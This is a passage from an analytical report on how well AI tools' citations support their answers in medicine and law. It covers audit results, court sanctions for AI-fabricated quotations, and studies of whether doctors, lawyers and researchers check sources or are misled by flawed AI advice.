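In the most detailed recent audit, *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions generated from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They made the task easier by giving the models the relevant sections, and told them to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Software checked whether the quotation appeared in the guideline. A language model then judged whether the quotation supported every part of the claim, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two human checkers on a sample. The table shows results for six of the 14 models,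 as percentages of the claims each model made.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Fully supported once a judge searches the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

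Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted the guideline accurately, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. In one answer, it wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The passage it quoted from the guideline gives the dose and purpose but not when to start, which a doctor needs to know to follow the advice.

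Nearly all of the other two-thirds of Opus 5's claims had partial support. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the same sections for the missing evidence, the supported share rose to 85.1 per cent. Opus 5 had usually read the evidence and quoted too little of it, which is a much milder fault than making claims up. But a doctor who sees only the quotation can't tell which has happened.

Some of the mismatches would matter more in patient care. In 40 of Opus 5's 645 claims with quotations, the main problem was that the model made the guideline sound firmer than it was, for example by turning "should" into "must". In nine, it widened the group of patients the advice applied to.

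These results complicate the view that a stronger model matters more than its sources, because how a model has learned to cite seems to matter separately from how much it knows. The weakest models did badly, often because they misquoted or left claims without a citation, but GPT-5 mini did twice as well as Opus 5. The Claude models wrote longer sentences, so each quotation had to support more, but they did worse than GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length. Most models improved when the researchers explicitly told them to quote evidence for every point.

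Judges also differ on what counts as support. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) had two physicians and GPT-5.5 each judge 300 cited claims. One borderline claim was that a patient with a kidney-function score of 72 needed no change of dose, but the only guidance in its source was that the drug was not recommended below 30. Physicians accepted 82 per cent of such one-step inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68 per cent, so automated audits probably report more failures than doctors would. But the doctors may be too lenient. Ruling out a drug below 30 doesn't establish whether the dose should be reduced at 60, and a physician who accepts the inference is probably relying on remembered knowledge that isn't in the source.

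The same work suggests that training can reduce the problem. The physicians judged that 29.9 per cent of the cited claims lacked support when the model was trained only to reach right answers, compared with 5.2 per cent for a model also trained to cite faithfully. The sample deliberately included extra bad citations, so neither figure is an ordinary error rate, but the gap between them is large.

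### Support in legal answers

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested this claim and those of its rivals with just over 200 questions. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave false or misleading answers to more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool did so for a third. All three did better than GPT-4 without search.

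Those rates combine two kinds of failure. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong, or if it was right but "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis could defend its slogan only by counting a citation as sound whenever it linked to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would be free of hallucinations.

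Court opinions are unusually easy to misread because judges set out arguments they go on to reject. Westlaw's tool said the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that when a defrauded lender takes back the collateral, this counts as the return of part of the loan money. The court held the opposite. The case is real and on the right subject, so a lawyer who only skimmed it might think it confirmed the answer.

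Court filings show the same pattern. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 court matters on one public list of AI errors involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

The commercial tools have changed since 2024, and the newer studies mostly test systems that researchers built themselves. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, asked eight such systems about European data-protection law and a national civil code. They counted a claim as a hallucination if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. For the best system, GPT-5 with an ordinary keyword search, 1.5 per cent of claims about data protection and 1.2 per cent of claims about the civil code were hallucinations. Because its answers made many claims, 20.1 per cent of its data-protection answers and 8.3 per cent of its civil-code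 answers contained at least one hallucination.

When Das and colleagues replaced keyword search with a search that matches passages by meaning, GPT-5's share of flawed answers on data protection rose from 20.1 to 36.2 per cent. The model was the same, so the difference came from the passages it received. This is some of the clearest evidence that sources still matter when the model is fairly strong.

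Demir tested what models do when the right source is missing. The experiment adapts a test in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks the holding, or ruling, for which the court cited an earlier case. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six general-purpose models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of these questions, with Gemini 3.8 Flash the best and the much older GPT-4o mini the worst. All six were fairly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so a stronger model on a higher setting would probably pick a wrong holding less often.

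Demir also tested decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked a holding in 30 per cent of the altered questions, but it also chose "none of these" for 26 per cent of the questions that had a right answer. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed cut its wrong citations by half.

AI can also check citations after they are written, but it raises many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4 per cent of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was 55.0 per cent. These figures imply that about six in ten of its flags were wrong. It took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and every model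 did poorly on the subtler errors.

### Ten citations in one answer

Even a high rate of support for single citations can leave many answers with a flaw. Suppose each of ten citations supports its claim with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so about four answers in ten contain at least one citation that fails. The table gives the chance that every citation holds for other rates and numbers. Its last column uses 33 citations because that is the average number of references that OpenEvidence returned for each of Lotan's prompts.

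| Chance that each citation holds | 5 citations | 10 citations | 33 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 72% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 18% |
| 85% | 44% | 20% | 0.5% |

Citation failures are probably not independent. If the search returns the wrong documents, or the model misinterprets the question, several citations will fail together. Several claims may also rest on the same page. If an answer has ten citations and each holds 95 per cent of the time, the share of answers with no failures could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no answer ever has more than one failure, to 95 per cent, if all ten citations only ever fail together.

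Real failures do seem to cluster in the same answers. In the SourceCheckup study, about 30 per cent of GPT-4o's statements lacked support. If those failures were independent, only 17 per cent of answers with five statements would be fully supported (0.7⁵). Slightly more than half of all its answers were fully supported, a share that would be possible with independent failures only if a typical answer had fewer than two statements.

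Errors also cluster in certain answers in Das and colleagues' data. GPT-5 with keyword search made 51 unsupported or contradicted claims across 149 answers on data protection. If these had been spread at random, about 106 answers would have had none, but 119 had none. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, made 154 such claims across 168 answers on the civil code. A random spread would have left about 67 answers without any, but the actual number was 91. Some of this clustering occurs because longer answers contain more claims that can fail.

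Because flaws cluster, the simple calculation overstates how many answers have a flaw but understates how bad the flawed ones are. This partly supports the SpheriCity specialists, who would reject a whole answer over one mistake. But a claim with a flawed citation can still be true. The vaccine figure that cited an eye study, for example, was roughly correct.

### Sources that don't apply

A cited source can exist without supporting the answer. In an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The answer they get is yes, with a citation to a rule that does set a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases. But the rule's next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This mistake might only make the person hurry, but telling someone they have 60 days when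 they have 30 could lose them their appeal.

Sources can also go out of date without any visible sign. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a later case that describes *Casey*, rather than *Casey* itself. No court has overturned that later case, and the citation list correctly marked it with a favourable symbol, but the rule the tool took from it was no longer valid.

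Filtering out overruled cases can make an answer harder to check. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case with a warning flag. If so, readers get no link for the statements that most need checking.

In medicine, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowing a guideline from applying it to a patient. Physicians wrote 1,536 test items and tied each medical claim in the marking criteria to a passage in a particular version of a source. Because a guideline's name does not prove that its advice applies, they also compared the patient with the guideline on points such as age, other illnesses, current medicines, type of sample, units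 of measurement and country. For example, a diabetes threshold for fasting blood would mislead if the patient had just eaten.

The ten models they tested included OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi-K3. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Recall what a named guideline recommends | 0.975–0.997 |
| Apply a guideline to a short case that states the question and the relevant facts | 0.292–0.658 |
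| Interpret a full laboratory report without being told the problem | 0.182–0.447 |

Every model scored almost perfectly on knowledge of the guidelines, but all earned less than half the marks on the laboratory reports. On those reports, they averaged 0.770 for identifying the important results, but only 0.165 for matching them to evidence and 0.160 for recommending what to do next.

The fall in scores is probably smaller than it looks. The recall questions were multiple choice, while the others required free text. Models had to name a source to earn the marks for matching evidence, although the instructions asked only for an interpretation. Most of the sources were Chinese, so a sound answer based on an American guideline may have lost marks. Scores for applying the evidence correctly were higher, at 0.366 on average and 0.702 for OpenEvidence. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows what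 a good human score would be.

Whether evidence applies to a patient is also partly a matter of opinion. Three senior physicians checked a sample of the marking, and they agreed less about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly than about any other stage of reasoning. An auditor can be almost certain that a paper exists, but two competent doctors may disagree about whether its findings fit a particular patient.

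### What retrieval has fixed

Retrieval has almost eliminated invented sources in medicine because software can copy a source's identifier from a database instead of having the model generate it. The author, title and date usually come with the identifier, so the model has fewer details to get wrong. But the model still writes the sentence around the link. In law, for example, it can credit an opinion to the wrong judge or call a minor ruling a landmark.

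AI answers have improved less at citing sources that support them than at citing sources that exist. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found no fabricated citations but found errors of interpretation in answers with accurate citations. Many of the remaining problems look fixable, since the models in Zhang's study had usually received the evidence they failed to cite, and changes to instructions or training improved the citations. The problem Demir describes is harder to fix because the model receives a similar source instead of the right one.

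Retrieval helps least with judging whether a source applies to the user's case. The 30-day and 60-day rules are nearly identical in wording and meaning, and which one applies depends on a fact about the case that no library contains. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want evaluators to give a tool credit for asking about a missing fact or stating the condition under which its answer holds. For the architect, a question about how many homes the building contains would be more useful than a third link to the statute.

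## Whether practitioners check the sources, and who answers for errors

Auditors find bad citations by opening and reading the source, and practitioners have to do the same. If the Denver architect never opens the statute, she won't learn about the four-dwelling limit, even though the link leads to it.

A practitioner using a textbook can leave some of the checking to others, because editors, reviewers and earlier readers have probably followed up at least a few of its references. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, a few seconds before that person reads it, so if the practitioner doesn't check the citations, probably nobody will.

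### What a check costs

Suppose that a citation fails to support an answer with probability *p*, that a check reveals the failure with probability *d*, and that an unnoticed failure costs the practitioner the equivalent of *L* minutes. A check that takes *t* minutes is then worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *t*.

If 5 per cent of citations fail and a five-minute check catches 80 per cent of those failures, each check has a 4 per cent chance of catching one. The check is therefore worthwhile when an unnoticed failure would waste more than 125 minutes (5 ÷ 0.04). The architect should open the statute, since redesigning the drainage for twelve flats would take far longer than that. If only 1 per cent of citations fail, the threshold rises to 625 minutes, or more than ten hours.

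A better tool therefore gives its users less reason to check, which can cancel out the improvement. If a practitioner checks every citation from the weaker tool, 1 per cent of them fail unnoticed (5 per cent × 20 per cent). Switching to the better tool and no longer checking saves the practitioner time, but 1 per cent still fail unnoticed.

An error may harm someone other than the professional who relied on the answer. A wrong dose mostly harms the patient, but the doctor has to spend five minutes checking it. Professional duties and court sanctions make the person who could have checked bear some of the consequences.

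Hardly anyone can check every source. OpenEvidence returned about 33 references per prompt in the audit by Lotan and colleagues, and checking them at five minutes each would take two and three-quarter hours. Even finding out whether references exist can be slow. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used software to look up 2.2 million references from published papers, which left 2,530 that the software couldn't match. Sixteen people then took about a month to check those by hand. Working full-time, they would have spent about an hour on each reference, though they probably had other work and these were the hardest cases. They didn't check whether the sources supported the claims.

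### Unopened links and satisfied readers

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, observed how people use links when nobody points them out. Twelve undergraduates asked nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, general questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and judged whether the answers were accurate.

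The students' hover and click rates for references stayed below 25 per cent for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems such as Qwen whose references scored poorly for accuracy.

How careless the students were depends on whether the click rates are per reference or per answer. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in another part of the study, so clicking on 12 per cent of references would mean about one click per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. If the rate is per answer, the students opened no source for about seven answers in eight. Either way, they had little to lose from a wrong answer about leaves. Ding and colleagues found similar results, with lay participants checking about one cited answer in ten.

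Professionals may behave differently when a decision depends on the answer, but the little evidence available doesn't suggest that they check everything. Few of the German trainee doctors mentioned opening the AI's sources, and only one of the ten NASA scientists set out to check citations. None of these studies recorded which sources doctors or lawyers open during ordinary work.

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians at a hospital in Beer-Sheva, Israel, supplied 50 dilemmas about patients that they couldn't settle without consulting the literature. For the first 25, the physicians questioned GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence themselves and rated the final answers. For the other 25, research staff questioned the same three systems, and a researcher wrote a fourth answer to each after searching by hand. The physicians rated these answers,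 which were all in the same format, without knowing who or what had written them. A researcher who hadn't seen the ratings looked up the citations.

About 65 per cent of o1's citations did not exist, while OpenEvidence invented none, yet the physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. The median rating for AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages. Satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to the quality of the citations, including their relevance and the journals' prestige. The human researcher's sources all existed, and the physicians rated the researcher's answers significantly higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but not significantly higher overall.

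Ben Shitrit and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation against other available evidence. Their study can't establish this, because the hospital's ethics board did not let the physicians use the answers in treating patients, so they made no decisions that could show it. The researchers also didn't report whether the physicians opened any references, and they didn't assess whether the advice was right. The questionnaire asked mainly about qualities such as clarity, length and time saved, and an answer with invented references can do well on all of these and even be correct.

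Five physicians from one hospital can't represent doctors in general. But they approved of o1 even though most of its references were invented, which is a warning to anyone who uses doctors' approval to validate a tool.

### How researchers handle references

Even researchers, who work with citations all the time, don't always check them. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 41.5 per cent said they copy reference entries into their papers without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 said they cite papers that AI suggests without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 23 said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. Yet 86.7 per cent also reported verifying citations. Some may check only part of what they cite, and some may have given the answer that made them look good.

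Invalid references do reach published papers, although they make up a small share of all references. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security and found that 604 of them (1.07 per cent) had an invalid reference, meaning one that was untraceable or had seriously wrong details. The share of papers affected averaged 0.89 per cent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 per cent in 2025. Overall, about one reference in 3,000 was invalid. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, studied a much larger collection of papers, estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, and finds that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of them.

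Some citation errors come from people copying references without checking them, which they did before language models could write references. Sixteen papers cite a well-known article on image recognition under the same wrong title, and Xu and colleagues traced the probable source to a "cite" button on a conference website.

In a more harmful case, a short letter reported in 1980 that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, recount that other publications have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. By 2017, fewer than a fifth of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients. The source was real, but many who cited it evidently missed or ignored its limits.

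Fang and colleagues also asked 203 researchers with experience of peer review what makes citations hard to check. The most common answer was lack of time, at 87.7 per cent, while 63.1 per cent had trouble finding the exact passage and 40.4 per cent couldn't always get access to the cited paper. In 12 interviews before the survey, reviewers said they concentrated on the few citations that a paper's main argument depends on. This is a sensible use of limited time, but errors in the other citations can still get through. Fewer than one in twenty of those invited completed the survey, and those who did may care more about citations than most.

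Reviewers also don't see checking as their job. One told Fang and colleagues, "I see checking the literature as primarily the author's responsibility." In the GhostCite survey, 91.5 per cent of researchers held authors mainly responsible for accurate citations, but 74.5 per cent also thought that peer review was bad at catching citation errors. An author who copies references unchecked therefore has little reason to assume that a reviewer will find the mistakes.

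### Lower trust, similar edits

If practitioners don't check sources mainly because they lack time and have trouble finding the relevant passages, showing the evidence beside each claim should help. PaperTrail, the interface that flags unsupported claims, does this. The 26 NASA researchers who tried it had about 20 minutes to edit a 300-word draft about four papers on Mars exploration, and did a similar task with ordinary citations.

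Their trust in the model averaged 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the model's draft survived the editing, on a scale where 1 means that the researcher changed nothing. It averaged 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, which was not a significant difference. They suggest three explanations:

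1. Learning an unfamiliar display took time and attention away from editing.
2. The researchers became more sceptical of the model but trusted the system as a whole because it was open about the model's errors.
3. The display made some researchers more trusting and others less so, and the two effects cancelled out in the average.

There is some evidence for the first. The participating researchers rated PaperTrail as harder to use, and more than half complained about the time limit. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." The second is plausible because the questionnaire asked only about trust in the model. If the third were right, reliance should have varied more from person to person with PaperTrail, and it did (a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.21). But the spread of trust scores hardly changed, and 26 people are too few to settle the question.

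The measure of reliance may also be misleading. It counts edits whether or not they corrected anything, so a researcher who checks a draft carefully and finds it sound gets the same score as one who doesn't check it. One participant made no edits but asked the chatbot questions to verify the text. PaperTrail may have prompted more checking than the editing scores show, though people made only a few more clicks with it, and that difference wasn't significant either.

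### The lawyer's duty to verify

American lawyers answer to the court for what they file. After the first scandals over invented cases, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text. Elrod (2026) explains in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the court dropped the idea because lawyers already had a duty to submit accurate information. Florida's court rules are more explicit and now require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

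In the *Fletcher* case, a lawyer filed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. She told the court she had relied on public versions of the cases, and did not admit using AI until the judges asked her directly. They fined her $2,500, partly for being evasive. Chief Judge Elrod wrote that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risks of using AI.

Another court has made clear that buying a specialised tool doesn't remove the duty. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer was appealing against the increase the trial judge had made to his client's sentence for a leading role in drug trafficking. A member of his staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, the legal database Westlaw's AI platform, and the lawyer spent six hours adding to its draft. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file was called "CoCounsel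 Skill Results".

They then found three quotations that don't appear in the cited sources. The brief also said the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. Because the sources are real, checking only that they existed would not have revealed these errors. The lawyer admitted that AI had produced the errors and that he hadn't reviewed the draft properly.

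The judges held that the duty to verify citations applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", and warned that even tools from trusted legal publishers make mistakes. They relied on American Bar Association guidance, which many states adapt for their own rules. Under a comment on the association's Model Rule 1.1, a lawyer's duty of competence includes keeping up with relevant technology, and Rule 5.3 covers the supervision of assistants. The judges also cited the association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) on the risks of relying on AI without thinking. In their view, the lawyer could not leave supervision of the AI's work to staff.

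The lawyer had a clean record over 40 years. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client's appeal also had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

Penalties vary widely. In another Sixth Circuit case, *Whiting v. City of Athens*, two lawyers used more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six Figure Sanctions* puts the sanctions at over $100,000. If a lawyer expects a penalty of that size, a five-minute check is worthwhile even when the chance of a bad citation is small.

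### How many cases there are

The usual count of court cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British list had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

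With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. The tool is usually unknown, but those named in incidents up to December 2025 include ChatGPT, Claude, and the AI products of Westlaw and LexisNexis, according to Social Science Space.

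The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools. But he may still find more cases from this year, as he seems to have done for earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his total at 712 in late December 2025. Adding the quarterly figures for 2026 gives 2,102, which is 232 short of the November total. The difference is presumably older decisions that he found later.

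Errors may also have become harder to spot. Elrod observes that AI used to invent cases but now often produces false quotations from real ones. A clerk can quickly catch an invented case by searching for its name in a database, but has to read the opinion to catch a false quotation.

Elrod and Charlotin draw opposite conclusions from the same database. In February, Elrod cited its figure of 239 American cases involving lawyers as evidence that the problem was getting worse. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." They may both have a point. 2,334 decisions are few compared with the number of filings courts receive worldwide, but each takes up a judge's time and can harm a client.

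In an analysis of 114 such cases published by Stanford CIS, the lawyers overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms. These lawyers often have little help, while large firms can have juniors check every citation before filing. But many lawyers work alone or in small firms anyway, so the finding alone doesn't show that they are more careless than lawyers at large firms.

### Whether the practitioner can be the safeguard

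The courts treat the practitioner as the main safeguard. Their best argument is that only the practitioner knows the facts of the case, so the practitioner has to decide whether a source applies. Testing an AI tool beforehand would not reveal that an architect's client owns twelve flats, or that a patient had eaten before a blood test.

A duty on the practitioner also covers tools that nobody has tested yet. OpenEvidence released new models in September 2026, three months after two large evaluations of its answers. A certificate based on either evaluation would already be out of date, whereas a lawyer's duty to read the cited case doesn't change when the software does. A certificate that excused practitioners from checking would also give them less reason to check, which would cancel some of the benefit of a safer tool, as in the example of the five-minute check.

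The court cases also show that checking sources can catch errors. The judges in *Farris* and *Fletcher* found the false quotations by comparing the briefs with the cited opinions, which the lawyers could have done before filing.

Critics reply that a safeguard has to work given how people actually behave. Ben Shitrit and colleagues conclude that doctors shouldn't be the gatekeepers for information from these tools, because satisfied doctors failed to distinguish good citations from bad ones. A rule can also assign blame for errors without making them much less likely. Lawyers have had years of warnings, training and published sanctions, yet courts still issued more than 1,300 decisions about invented material in 2026.

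Practitioners may not get better at catching errors with practice. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Gary Klein suggesting that people develop reliable intuition only when a task has stable patterns and they find out whether they were right. A model's errors follow few patterns that users can learn, and users often never discover the ones they missed. Ben Shitrit and colleagues worry that skills may decline. They cite a study in which doctors who had worked with AI some of the time for three months then found fewer precancerous growths during colonoscopies without it, and they ask whether literature-searching skills could fade in the same way. The comparison is speculative, because spotting a growth on a screen is very different from searching for papers.

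The strongest argument for independent validation is that one audit can serve every user. If 10,000 doctors each spend five minutes a day checking the same tool's references, they use more than 800 hours a day, and each learns about only a handful of answers. A team of auditors could test thousands of answers in far less time and publish how often the references fail. The auditors also need to be independent of the vendor, because vendors can overstate their tools' reliability, as LexisNexis did with its "hallucination-free" slogan.

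Software could also have prevented the most obvious errors in *Farris*. A text search can show in seconds that the three quotations don't appear in the cited sources. Zhang and colleagues used such a search to test models' quotations from medical guidelines. The product could run the same search on every draft before showing it, so relying on a tired lawyer to do this check makes little sense.

Harder checks still need people. Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, is a charity whose free service compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. The service can show that a case doesn't exist, but a person has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument. Only a lawyer who knows the client will notice that a brief concedes a point unnecessarily. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider having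 courts run AI checks themselves. But GPT-5 raised many false alarms in their separate study, *Who Checks the Citations?*, and each one would take somebody time to check.

A more basic limit of validation is that it gives only an average. A doctor who learns that 95 per cent of a tool's citations hold up still doesn't know whether the one on the screen does. The average may be enough for a low-risk question, just as doctors use a reference work without reading every study behind it, but it isn't enough for a dangerous drug or a brief on which someone's sentence depends.

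Ben Shitrit and colleagues want health systems to provide tools that cite only verified sources, with working links, and that flag uncertainty and high-risk advice. The doctor would still check each recommendation against the patient's case and could sign a record of the review. These critics disagree with the courts mainly about how many errors practitioners should have to catch alone. The signature may be the weakest part of their plan, because the lawyers in *Fletcher* and *Farris* were also formally responsible for their briefs and still didn't read the cases.

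## Whether expertise protects against a persuasive wrong answer

Practitioners who don't open the sources can still check an answer against what they already know. A cardiologist who reads that labetalol starts at 500 mg twice a day doesn't need a link to doubt it. If professionals can usually catch errors in their own field this way, they can reasonably rely on a tool that is sometimes wrong, and leaving citations unread matters less. A trainee doctor interviewed by Dreher and colleagues said of AI answers, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it."

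Expertise protects against a persuasive wrong answer only if the practitioner knows the right answer and keeps to it when the tool gives a different one. Suppose that, among the questions the tool gets wrong, a practitioner working alone would have got a share *q* right, and keeps to a share *k* of those right answers after seeing the tool's wrong ones. The practitioner then ends up right on about *q* × *k* of these questions. A doctor with a *q* of 90 per cent and a *k* of 80 per cent would still be right on 72 per cent. In puzzling cases, the same doctor's *q* and *k* might be only 50 and 60 per cent, which leaves 30 per cent. Doctors often turn to AI because a case puzzles them, so their expertise may protect them least on the questions they actually ask.

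### Planted errors and trained doctors

The most direct test took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

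Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors earned marks for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their top choice and sensible next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those with flawed advice 73.3 per cent.

The raw gap is 11.6 points, but the trial's headline result is an adjusted gap of 14.0 points. An adjusted gap estimates what the gap would be if the groups had matched on characteristics such as experience. Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but with 22 doctors in each, chance can easily make one group stronger. If the doctors who got the flawed advice would otherwise have scored 2.4 points higher than the rest, a 14.0-point effect would appear as a raw gap of 11.6. The public registration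 doesn't name the characteristics that the researchers adjusted for. That omission matters little here, because the confidence interval for the adjusted gap, 8.3 to 19.7 points, includes the raw gap.

Both figures understate the effect of wrong advice, because they include three cases that had no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points. For the top diagnosis alone, where the averages were 90.5 and 76.1 per cent, it was about 29 points. On that assumption, doctors who received a flawed recommendation still earned roughly 60 per cent of the marks for their top diagnosis, so the errors misled many of them but not most. Some avoided the errors because they never consulted ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group did consult it.

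No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether doctors with partly flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that there was no untrained group either, so the training may have reduced the harm even though it didn't prevent it. Sánchez also describes an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, which suggests that the problem is partly how people take advice in general. A course on the weaknesses of language models wouldn't necessarily fix that.

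### Rare blood diseases

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at West China Hospital in Chengdu, compared 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels of experience from just past residency to consultant haematologist. Each doctor diagnosed five real cases three times, first from the admission record alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

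The model's list of diagnoses helped the two groups who weren't haematologists, and their scores were no longer significantly different from the specialists'. The haematologists, whose scores started high, did not improve significantly. But when the list left out the right diagnosis, which Yu and colleagues call a biased response, doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. The odds of an answer not improving were about 46 times as high as when the list included the right diagnosis, although the confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868. Reading the model's reasoning didn't help.

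This figure is weaker evidence of doctors being misled than it seems. Yu and colleagues grouped unchanged answers with worse ones, so a doctor who ignored a useless list counts the same as one who was misled by it. A list without the right diagnosis was unlikely to improve anyone's answer. The figure also combines all 28 doctors, so it can't show whether haematologists resisted better. The study does show that the less experienced doctors' gains depended on the model being right. They relied on the model's knowledge and could not make up for it when it was missing.

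The doctors also rated the model's information lower when the list lacked the right diagnosis. They gave these ratings after learning the answer, so the ratings don't show that anyone spotted the problem in time.

### Skin diseases and fluent explanations

The best evidence that expertise protects people comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a different title. An image classifier made the diagnoses, and for some participants GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, explained each one. Others saw only the prediction and its confidence level, or a heat map, or similar images.

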